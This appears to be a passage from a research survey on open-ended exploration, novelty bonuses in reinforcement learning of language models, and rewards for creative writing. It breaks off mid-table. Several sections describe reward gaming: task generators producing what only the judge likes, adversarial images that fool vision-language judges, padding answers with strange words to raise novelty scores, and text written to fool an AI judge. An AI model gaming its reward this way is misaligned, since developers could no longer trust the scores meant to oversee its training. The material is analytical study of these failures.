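This comes close to the working definition of creativity, which requires both novelty and value. But the designer has to define both. If the designer didn't include a region for hanging chairs, a hanging chair has to compete with stools. A fixed table also fills up eventually, and then the search can only replace entries with better ones. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* adds that the archive can replay a stored skill but cannot break it into parts for use elsewhere.

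Language models can now generate the candidates. *QD-Rec* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to recommendations from a fixed pool of items. The same item may be worth choosing for several reasons, so the search looks for good pairs of items and reasons. Across four subject areas, it achieved the highest average quality in most tests judged by a language model. People also rated its recommendations above those from methods that reorder a list to make it more varied. The human ratings are stronger evidence, since a language model may favour the kind of reasons that language models write.

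### Asking a language model what is worth learning

Choosing the regions and the measure of quality by hand is impractical when the number of possible tasks is unlimited. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) delegate part of this choice to a language model. They reason that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, and that language models train on that writing.

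OMNI starts from learning progress, which it measures by recent changes in the agent's success rate at each task. This rules out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but an agent could still keep rearranging cutlery in slightly different ways indefinitely. OMNI therefore tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others are interesting. It multiplies the chance of practising a task the model labels boring by 0.001.

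The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The test included 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible. If all 105 possible tasks showed equal learning progress, the boring ones would take up 86% of the agent's practice without the filter and 0.6% with it. The table gives median results from ten runs. An agent counts as having learned a task if it succeeds at least 20% of the time.

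| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Success at interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 78% |

With the filter, agents even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect it seven times. But the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and their prompt included examples of how to choose. The result shows that a language model can spot near-duplicates and that skipping them helps. It is weaker evidence that the model can make finer judgements about what is worth learning.

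In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4 invent tasks and write code to check whether the agent had done them. Agents trained on these tasks learned 13 of them. Agents given random tasks learned two with learning progress and none without it. One random task was to break an egg, leave a potato in the sink and cut up some bread. The researchers prompted GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so its agents may have learned more mostly because their tasks were easier.

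The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has language models program whole new environments along with the tasks. It also adds a second judgement after generating each task, finding the most similar ones in its archive and asking a model whether the new one is interestingly different. The paper compares this to a researcher checking the literature before publishing. This judgement relies partly on the observation that evaluating a good solution is often easier for models than producing one.

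### When the judge becomes the target

These judges learn from past human taste, so they may recognise what people have already found interesting but dismiss something whose value nobody has yet noticed. A judge is also a proxy, so a system that optimises for its approval may find ways to exploit it.

Zhang and colleagues raise the second objection themselves. They expect any model of interest to show faults once it becomes a target, so a task generator trained to satisfy the judge might eventually produce tasks that only the judge rates as interesting. They propose collecting new human ratings of the judge's decisions as often as necessary and retraining it on them. They also argue that simple formulas for novelty or diversity are worse, because they have repeatedly led to trivial results. Retraining would correct the faults that raters notice, but the system would keep needing new human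 ratings. It would do little about the first objection, since raters have conventional tastes too.

An experiment with pictures suggests that the worry about exploitation is justified. Picbreeder was a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked and letting the program vary them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the people with vision-language models. The paper describes some of the resulting images as "something like adversarial attacks", inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses.

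The researchers also gave the models made-up personalities to see whether the images would become more varied. With ten personalities, the images were less visually varied, apparently because each personality kept returning to its own favourites. With 1,000, the images covered the widest range of subjects of any version tested. Each personality saw only 100 sampled images from the archive, so it usually had to start from something others had made. The researchers think this may have helped, but they have not ruled out that each of the 1,000 personalities also kept to its own narrow range.

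It is also uncertain whether language models share human taste. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and guessed its ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. Nobody told the players that a test on all the recipes would follow, and they earned nothing extra for learning them.

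In the potion game, people gradually explored and learned, each in their own way. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model differed little. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as the university students in the original study, helped only slightly. However, the models chose for themselves in the game, whereas OMNI has a model judge what people would find interesting. A model could judge this well and still play the game badly. The game was also small, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

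*Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that even when open-ended agents have no fixed task, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress, whether it is prediction error, novelty or a judge's opinion. A language model makes that signal more flexible, but somebody still has to decide to trust it.

### Comparing the measures with human play

Another way to assess intrinsic rewards is to ask whether they rise when an agent plays more like a person. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded over two billion steps of play by up to seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and Minecraft. They then calculated three measures for each agent's whole record:

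- Input entropy is how evenly the agent spread its time over different images.
- Information gain is how much the record reveals about the rules of the game.
- Empowerment is how much the agent's actions determine what it sees next.

For example, an agent can have up to two bits of empowerment if its four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, but it has none if they all lead to the same outcome. A television showing static also provides none, because the agent's actions don't affect the picture.

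To measure similarity to people, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then divided the number of different images that both the agent and the human players had seen by the number that either had. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with this similarity and with the task reward, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Similarity to human play | Task reward |
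|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain matched human play better than the task reward did. But these results come from only 26 combinations of agent and game. In four of those, the agent did nothing, which probably strengthened the correlations because these agents scored lowest on almost everything. The human recordings were fairly short, and the players' instructions are unknown. The measures also showed a familiar weakness in Minecraft, where the agent that acted at random scored highest on both, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images.

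*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents in the game Crafter. Adults and children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers measured players' progress by how much of the map they covered and how many milestones they reached, such as making a pickaxe. The agents were trained for a million steps on one of two intrinsic rewards. NovelD rewards crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and APT rewards spreading out over different states.

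Adults did better than both kinds of agent on every measure of progress, although they took only about 2,700 actions on average. NovelD agents did about as well as the children except at covering the map. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. They had no experience of anything before training, while 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft, according to the preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025).

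Adults who made more progress had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, only entropy and empowerment were clearly linked to progress. The study measures information gain by how often a player has tried each action in each situation, so a player can score highly by trying many actions that do nothing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try more of these actions because they know less about which ones will work.

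Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers therefore suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later. This is reasonable to test, but the data do not establish that people were seeking control. The researchers summed empowerment over all the situations a player had experienced, so players who got further in the game would tend to have more of it, whatever their motives. The sample was also small, with 24 adults and 26 children.

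Empowerment came last in the Atari and Minecraft comparison but looked important in Crafter. Differences between the games may explain part of this. In Breakout, nearly every action moves the paddle, so even random play scores highly on empowerment, whereas a Crafter player has to gather materials and make tools to gain more control.

Goals may matter too. In the preprint, children who more often talked to themselves about goals ("I need to mine some stuff") also reached more milestones per attempt. The correlation was 0.8, but there were only ten children. None of the three measures includes anything like setting a goal.

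*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that simulated agents explored more thoroughly when rewarded for information gain than when rewarded for novelty, whether they used simple tables or a learned model of the world. The paper also proposes combining information gain with empowerment, since an agent needs an accurate model of the world to work out how much control it has.

### Surprise as a guide to discovery

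Science offers a harder test, because a discovery has to be true as well as new. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, and use the results to propose more. The system favours lines of enquiry that have produced Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence changes a belief.

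To measure a belief, the program asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before seeing the results and once out of ten after. The program starts from an even prior and adds the answers as evidence, so the estimated chance that the hypothesis holds is 9/12, or 0.75, before the results and 10/22, or 0.45, after them. The Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two full probability distributions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is 2.43 nats here.

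The search uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the estimate crosses 0.5 and 0 if it doesn't. This hypothesis gets a 1. If the answers had gone from ten out of ten to six out of ten, the estimate would have fallen only from 0.92 to 0.77, and the reward would have been 0. To choose what to explore next, the program adds a bonus for lines of enquiry it has rarely tried, much like a count bonus.

Across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses each, the system found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. These counts measured what surprised the language model, so Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with advanced degrees in science and technology to rate the findings. They compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives average human ratings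 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was far better at finding things that surprised people, but people rated those findings no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The raters may also have found most hypotheses about these datasets fairly interesting, which would leave little room for any reward to do better. Either way, the result is a problem for learned judges like OMNI's, because searching for what the model rated as interesting did not produce findings that people found more interesting.

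The system can also reward the same discovery more than once, because it compares every hypothesis with what the model believed at the start. Suppose it finds that a drug works in adults over 60, contrary to expectation. It may then count the drug working in adults over 65 as a second surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), human experts found that 30% of the supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience, and 25% in social science, followed from earlier discoveries.

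The paper's remedy is to update the model's beliefs with earlier findings before measuring surprise, and to search for a wider variety of hypotheses. These changes raised total surprise, measured against the updated beliefs, by an average of 31% across five fields. The new search was designed to increase that quantity, so the gain is weak evidence that people would value the extra findings.

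## Novelty bonuses in training language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a sum or writing code that must pass tests. The model is the policy, and each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action. The task reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers. Each answer gets an advantage:

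A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, like the agent in the 20-door corridor before its first success.

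### Settling on one method

GRPO gives two correct answers the same advantage even if they use different methods. Suppose four of eight answers solve a problem by one method, one solves it by another, and three fail. Training reinforces the first method four times and the second once, so the first appears more often in the next group and gets an even larger share of the reinforcement. Eventually the second method may stop appearing, and training can't reinforce a method the model never tries. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, call this exploration collapse.

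Accuracy alone can hide the collapse. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 3% and pass@8 is 24%.

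Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, the model has a 20% chance of solving each of six problems and no chance on the other four. Its pass@1 is 12% and its pass@32 is almost 60%. Training raises the 20% to 90%. Pass@1 rises to 54%, but pass@32 is still about 60%, because the model solves the same six problems. If the model also loses the only method that worked on one of them, pass@32 falls to 50%, while pass@1 is 45%, still far above the original 12%.

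According to Zhai and colleagues, earlier work on mathematical reasoning similarly found that models without this training caught up with the trained ones, given enough attempts.

### What counts as a state

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigate the Unknown*, explain why novelty bonuses work badly when they compare prefixes. A prefix is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and it is an obvious choice because it determines what the model writes next. However, short prefixes greatly outnumber long ones. Five answers with lengths of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens contain 2,434 prefixes. More than half of these are no longer than 253 tokens, while the longest 152 all come from one answer. A network that learns what is familiar from such data is therefore trained on far more beginnings than endings. Processing every prefix also takes a lot of computation.

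Treating the whole answer as one state avoids both problems, but a reworded answer can still look like a new idea. Hu and colleagues therefore compare the strategies that answers use. In their example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two answers that use the quadratic formula share a strategy even if one writes out more steps, while an answer that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 uses a different one.

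For an agent that uses tools or operates a phone, the state can be the observation that the environment returns after an action. Tapping a button at two slightly different points counts as two actions but produces the same screen.

### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues apply random network distillation to whole answers, so the predictor's error measures how unfamiliar a question and its answer are together. The program scales the errors so that the most unfamiliar answer in a batch gets a bonus of 0.5 and the least unfamiliar gets zero. It gives the bonus only to wrong answers and multiplies it by 40/(40 + n), where n appears to count training steps, so the bonus halves by step 40.

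The main tests used a model with 3 billion parameters. In Countdown-4, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, the bonus raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4%. On school-level word problems, it raised accuracy only from 80.8% to 82.5%. These results fit Gao and colleagues' view that the bonus helps most when correct answers are rare.

Gao and colleagues' main result, a 22% improvement on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, is a relative gain, from nine of 30 problems solved to 11. Pass@8 was the same as pass@1 both with and without the bonus, so there is little sign that the bonus made the final model's answers more varied. They also report that the predictor's error fell more slowly with the bonus, which they take as evidence of more varied answers during training. But the bonus rewards that error, so a slower fall was to be expected.

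Tuyls and co-workers measure novelty with the leverage score of an answer's hidden representation, the list of numbers h that the language model computes internally as it processes the answer. A standard form of the score is

hᵀ (λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹ h

The sum runs over earlier answers, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The score is high if h points in a direction that few earlier answers share. Suppose λ is 1 and nine earlier answers all had the representation (1, 0). Another (1, 0) scores 0.1, and a (0, 1) scores 1. In this simple case, a repeat of an answer already given n times scores 1/(n + 1), much like a count-based bonus. Because the score uses the model's own representations, two differently worded answers can count as similar if the model represents them similarly. Like other linear measures, though, it gives the untried combination (1, 1) a score close to zero after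 many (1, 0) and (0, 1) answers.

### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu and colleagues have a larger language model read eight answers to the same problem and group them by strategy. They then multiply each answer's advantage by a weight:

A′ = A / f^α

Here f is the number of answers in the same strategy group, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method favours rare strategies. Suppose five answers correctly use the quadratic formula, one correctly factors the equation, and two make the same mistake. Each correct answer starts with an advantage of 0.58. If α is 1, the factoring answer keeps its full advantage, while each answer that uses the formula gets 0.12. The five together then have the same weight as the one, which removes the extra weight that common strategies normally get.

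The weight also applies to wrong answers. The two that share a mistake each get half the usual penalty, while a wrong answer with a unique strategy gets the full penalty. That could discourage a promising approach that hasn't worked yet.

The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the average of pass@k over all values of k from 1 to 256. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions, and the physics problems come from olympiads.

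| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with strategy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 30.2% | 27.3% | 33.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Physics | 32.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Medical diagnosis | 68.2% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the average in three of the four tests, as one would expect if it narrows the range of methods. The weights reversed these drops, but on Humanity's Last Exam they only returned the model to its starting average.

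Hu and colleagues also compared the model's correct solutions to 20 AIME problems with published methods. After training, the model covered more of these methods on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one of the four, a geometry problem, it went from two of five known methods to all five. The baseline was the model before training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of reinforcement learning in general.

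### Rewarding answers that used to be unlikely

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measure novelty without a judge. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and calculate the probability p of each token of an answer under that copy. The novelty score s is the average of −log p over the 100 least probable tokens. An average over all tokens would hardly differ between answers, because answers in this experiment ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable.

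The program compares scores only among correct answers to the same problem:

r = task reward + 0.1 × (s − mean) / standard deviation

It limits the last fraction to between −2 and 2 and gives wrong answers no bonus. If three correct answers each have a task reward of 1, and their novelty scores are 4, 5 and 6, their total rewards are 0.88, 1 and 1.12.

Unlike a count bonus, this bonus doesn't fade as an answer becomes familiar. A method that was unlikely before training still earns it after the model has used the method a thousand times. The advantage is that the definition of novelty stays fixed, whereas it would shift during training if the program used the current model instead.

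The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. They first trained the model on example puzzle solutions, then separately applied two versions of reinforcement learning to the resulting model.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 16% |
| After example solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
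| Reinforcement learning, no bonus | 2.8% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning with bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning without a bonus raised pass@32 here, so a loss of range isn't inevitable. But passages in which the model proposed a tentative idea fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer, and passages in which it abandoned an approach fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus fully restored the number of passages abandoning an approach, and restored those proposing a tentative idea to about 60% of their earlier level.

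Maniparambil and colleagues think this restored ability to change course explains the higher score, but the direct evidence is thin. On the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, three of its 24 successful attempts contained the patterns they were looking for. That is a much higher rate than among its failed attempts (8 of 488), but the other 21 successes lacked those patterns. The model with the bonus solved seven more problems overall, which means the other model solved nine that it missed. Since each model was run only once, the lead could partly be luck. The researchers also took the mathematics result from the point in training where the model with the bonus did best at mathematics, which may overstate its performance.

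On the puzzles themselves, the bonus lowered performance on two and raised it on the other two. Accuracy on the Bridges puzzle was 79.5% without the bonus and 46–50% with it, depending on when the researchers measured.

### Why correctness matters

A page of random letters would be extremely improbable under the frozen model, so if wrong answers could receive this bonus, nonsense would receive the largest one. Restricting the bonus to correct answers rewards novelty only among answers that already have value. This fits the usual definition of creativity, which requires both novelty and value.

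The checker tests only the final answer, so some loopholes remain. A correct solution with 100 strange words scattered through it would get a high novelty score even if its reasoning were ordinary. The cap on the bonus limits how much a model can gain this way.

The larger drawback is that these methods can maintain several solutions but don't reward the search for a first one, which is when exploration is needed most. If every answer in a group is wrong, there is nothing to reward, and strategy weights don't help because they multiply advantages that are all zero. If just one answer is correct, its score equals the average, so it gets no bonus either.

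That is the argument for Gao and colleagues' opposite choice. When all five answers in a group are wrong, their bonus makes the unfamiliar ones more likely, so the model keeps trying different things. But the bonus can also reinforce bad answers. If one answer in five is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.5. Early in training, a bonus of 0.5 cancels this for the most unfamiliar wrong answer, which then receives no penalty. Shrinking the bonus over time reduces this risk.

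### Before or after the division

The same bonus can succeed or fail depending on whether the program adds it before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies this in training without a checker, where an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. This reward pushes the model towards the answer it already prefers, whether or not that answer is correct.

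Suppose 15 of 16 answers agree and earn 1 each, while the odd one out earns nothing. A bonus of c times −log of an answer's share of the group adds 2.77c to the odd answer's reward and 0.06c to each of the others, so the odd answer earns more in total if c is above 1/log 15, or about 0.37. Hwang and Hwang give the same threshold, 1/log(G − 1) for a group of G answers, when the program adds the bonus before the division.

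When the program adds the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, the bonus's weight c has to be about two to three times larger. The standard deviation of a set of ones and zeros is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between common and rare answers, but it doesn't increase a bonus added later. A weight that prevents collapse in one program may therefore fail in another that looks almost identical.

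In a test on competition mathematics, adding a bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability, so it can keep a correct answer among the samples but can't make it overtake a more common wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues add their bonus after the division for a different reason. A bonus added earlier can give a correct answer a negative advantage. For example, if the group contains only the three correct answers with rewards of 0.88, 1 and 1.12, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so penalises the most ordinary solution. Reducing the bonus weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Once a model solves a problem reliably, novelty alone determines what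 it learns from that problem. This might partly explain why accuracy on Bridges fell, though Maniparambil and colleagues did not test it.

### Exploring without a bonus

Zhai and colleagues found gains from reinforcement learning without any bonus when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They measured pass@(k, T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of search each. Repeated attempts with one search can't replace a second search that depends on the first, so k and T are not interchangeable.

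With 64 attempts and five rounds, the model solved 77 of 100 two-step questions before training and 81 after it. Its pass@1 fell from 36.3% to 33.5%. Imitating expert searches on the same training questions lowered the number solved to 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model to solve new problems. But a model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of these problems before training.

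They also tried a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The model trained with this bonus solved 78 questions, but a hardware conflict had stopped its training at step 700 of 1,000. The model without a bonus had also solved 78 at step 850. This shows that the model could improve without the bonus, but not that the bonus did harm. The bonus may have had little to add, because even before training the model used about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question.

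*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model generates its attempts rather than how it is rewarded. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in plain language. The program samples the strategy at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random, and the rest of the output at a lower one. Sometimes the prompt also includes a failed strategy and an instruction to write one that avoids the same flaws.

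In one example, an agent had to save a note as a .txt file. With ordinary sampling, it kept tapping slightly different points on the filename. With strategies, its taps spread across the dialogue box, and one landed on the menu that changes the file type.

Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of a set of hard programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with strategy-guided exploration, it solved 73% on average in a single attempt, while the best of the other methods reached 64%. Random network distillation made the model's choice of tokens more random, but it did not get past 69% and did worse than plain GRPO. This is weak evidence against such bonuses in general, because Szot and colleagues tested random network distillation only on this task and trained it for less time than their own method, strategy-guided exploration. Strategy-guided exploration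 also depends on the model having useful ideas to vary, and it barely helped a 600-million-parameter model.

Another alternative is to penalise repetition. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in a text-based household game that repeat an impossible action, and get the same error message, until they run out of steps. The researchers subtract 1/40 of the success reward whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same episode, so twenty repeats subtract half the success reward.

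In episodes of fixed length, a penalty of 1/40 for each repeated observation is equivalent to a bonus of 1/40 for each new one. If an episode has L observations and D of them are repeats, the penalty totals D/40 and the bonus totals (L − D)/40, so switching from one to the other changes the episode's reward by a constant L/40. The incentives differ when the agent can finish early. With the bonus, it can earn more by continuing to explore, whereas with the penalty it loses nothing by going straight to the goal.

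Dupty and colleagues trained two otherwise identical agents for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. In unfamiliar rooms, the penalty cut the share of repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6%, and the agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% without the penalty. The program detects repeats by matching text exactly, which works because the game uses a fixed set of messages. On a web page with a clock, every observation would count as new, as animated water did in Pokémon Red.

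### Is varied sampling curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that language-model agents explore at random and that researchers should stop calling this curiosity. Once training ends, the model's weights are fixed, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, generating many answers or searching through a tree of them changes how a program samples from those probabilities. Retrieving documents changes the text the model receives, but none of these methods updates a model of the environment.

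Their definition of a curious agent draws on the older work on prediction error and learning progress. It has four requirements, and a fifth for open-ended work:

- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions during the task, using what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly because they should improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the original observations have dropped out of the text it can process.
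- In open-ended work, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

Suppose an agent is studying a new material. An agent that only samples might generate 20 varied hypotheses, test them in any order and record each failure. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

The objection about fixed weights doesn't apply to the bonuses in this section, because they change the weights during training. Most still fail the first requirement because they measure how unusual the model's own text is, and a model can write something unusual without learning anything about the world. The penalty for repeated observations depends on the environment, but it involves no prediction.

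The second requirement is harder to apply. A model that reads the result of a failed experiment and proposes a better one has in some sense learned from it, even though its weights haven't changed. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether this kind of processing could meet part of what they require. They also define curiosity by how a system works, not by what it achieves. A system that only samples can still find a new proof if one of its attempts is right and a checker can recognise it.

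## Rewards for creative writing and how they are gamed

A program can't check whether a story is good the way it can check a sum, so developers who train language models to write fiction usually base the reward on people's preferences.

### Turning preferences into a score

A person reads two stories for the same prompt and picks the better one. A scalar reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a story and outputs a single number, r. Its training minimises

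−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into the estimated probability that a person prefers the first story. If the preferred story scores 2 and the other 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a model of this kind on 200,000 human choices.

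A language model can also judge stories. It reads them, often with a list of criteria called a rubric, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge using more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters had recorded only their choices, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the reasoning. They kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriter's and stayed the same when the two stories swapped places. They trained the judge to imitate these examples, then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

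The swap guards against a common bias, in which the order of the texts affects their scores. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) lists other known faults of language-model judges. They can be more lenient than people, miss small but meaningful differences, prefer longer texts, and sometimes favour models from their own family.

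### How much 68% agreement is worth

Li and colleagues trained a judge that agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed on 62%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60%, and a scalar reward model the same size as the trained judge on 54.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. No judge could reach 100%, because experts also disagree with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators were unanimous on 70.8% of short fiction comparisons.

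A judge that is right 68% of the time can help compare two writing models over hundreds of prompts, because many of its errors cancel out. It can also push training in the right direction on average. But its verdict on any single pair is unreliable, since almost one in three is wrong. The judge may also be less accurate in training, where it compares several drafts by the same model. These may be much more alike than the test pairs, which deliberately differed in features like pacing and dialogue. Training may also lead the model to write stories very different from those in the test, which the 68% figure doesn't cover.

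Asking the judge repeatedly improves its accuracy only slightly. When Jia and colleagues took eight votes from their own judge on each pair of creative texts, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.2%. It would have reached about 66% if the judge's errors had been independent. The judge evidently tends to repeat the same mistakes, and training can exploit such mistakes.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen in several ways.

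Sometimes the cause is just random error in the judge's scores. Suppose a judge scores 16 stories whose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its errors follow another bell curve of the same width. The top-scoring story will on average score 2.5 above the mean, but its quality will be only about 1.25 above, because half of its lead comes from the judge's errors. Choosing that story is still much better than choosing at random, and a more accurate judge would improve the choice further.

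A measure can also fail at extremes outside the data it came from. An unusual image in a short story is often the work of a careful writer, so a judge may learn to reward unusual images, and may then reward a text that contains nothing else. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes a similar test by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions with bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of ten.

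The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated example included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the chatbot to recognise them. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge doubts that people are very different from the models, and The Star gives no ratings from human readers that would settle the question.

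The third cause is deliberate exploitation. A writer who enters a competition with an AI judge might add a note explaining how perfectly the story meets the rules. Shevlin gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. Training can produce similar tricks without any intent, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

A formula from Motwani and colleagues shows when a flawed judge does more harm than good. If two drafts differ in quality by d, and the judge picks the better one with probability q, then letting it choose changes the expected quality by

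d × (q − ½)

compared with choosing at random. For drafts with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 and a judge that is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the drafts are equally good, there is nothing to gain. Pure noise can bring q down to ½, where the judge is useless. But if the worse draft contains something that fools the judge, q can fall below ½, and at 0.4 the choice loses 0.04. Motwani and colleagues call this last case, averaged over many pairs, "Goodharting". They also prove that, in an idealised form of training, a small enough step raises average quality whenever the average gain is positive. The condition has to hold again at every later step, after the drafts have changed.

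### What training found

Jia and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model once with a scalar reward model and once with a judge that compares pairs of texts. Most of the writing was in Chinese. The in-house score comes from a separate reward model that the researchers found agrees closely with people.

| Training | WritingBench, a public test | In-house test | Mean length | Mean length of self-explanation |
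|---|---|---|---|---|
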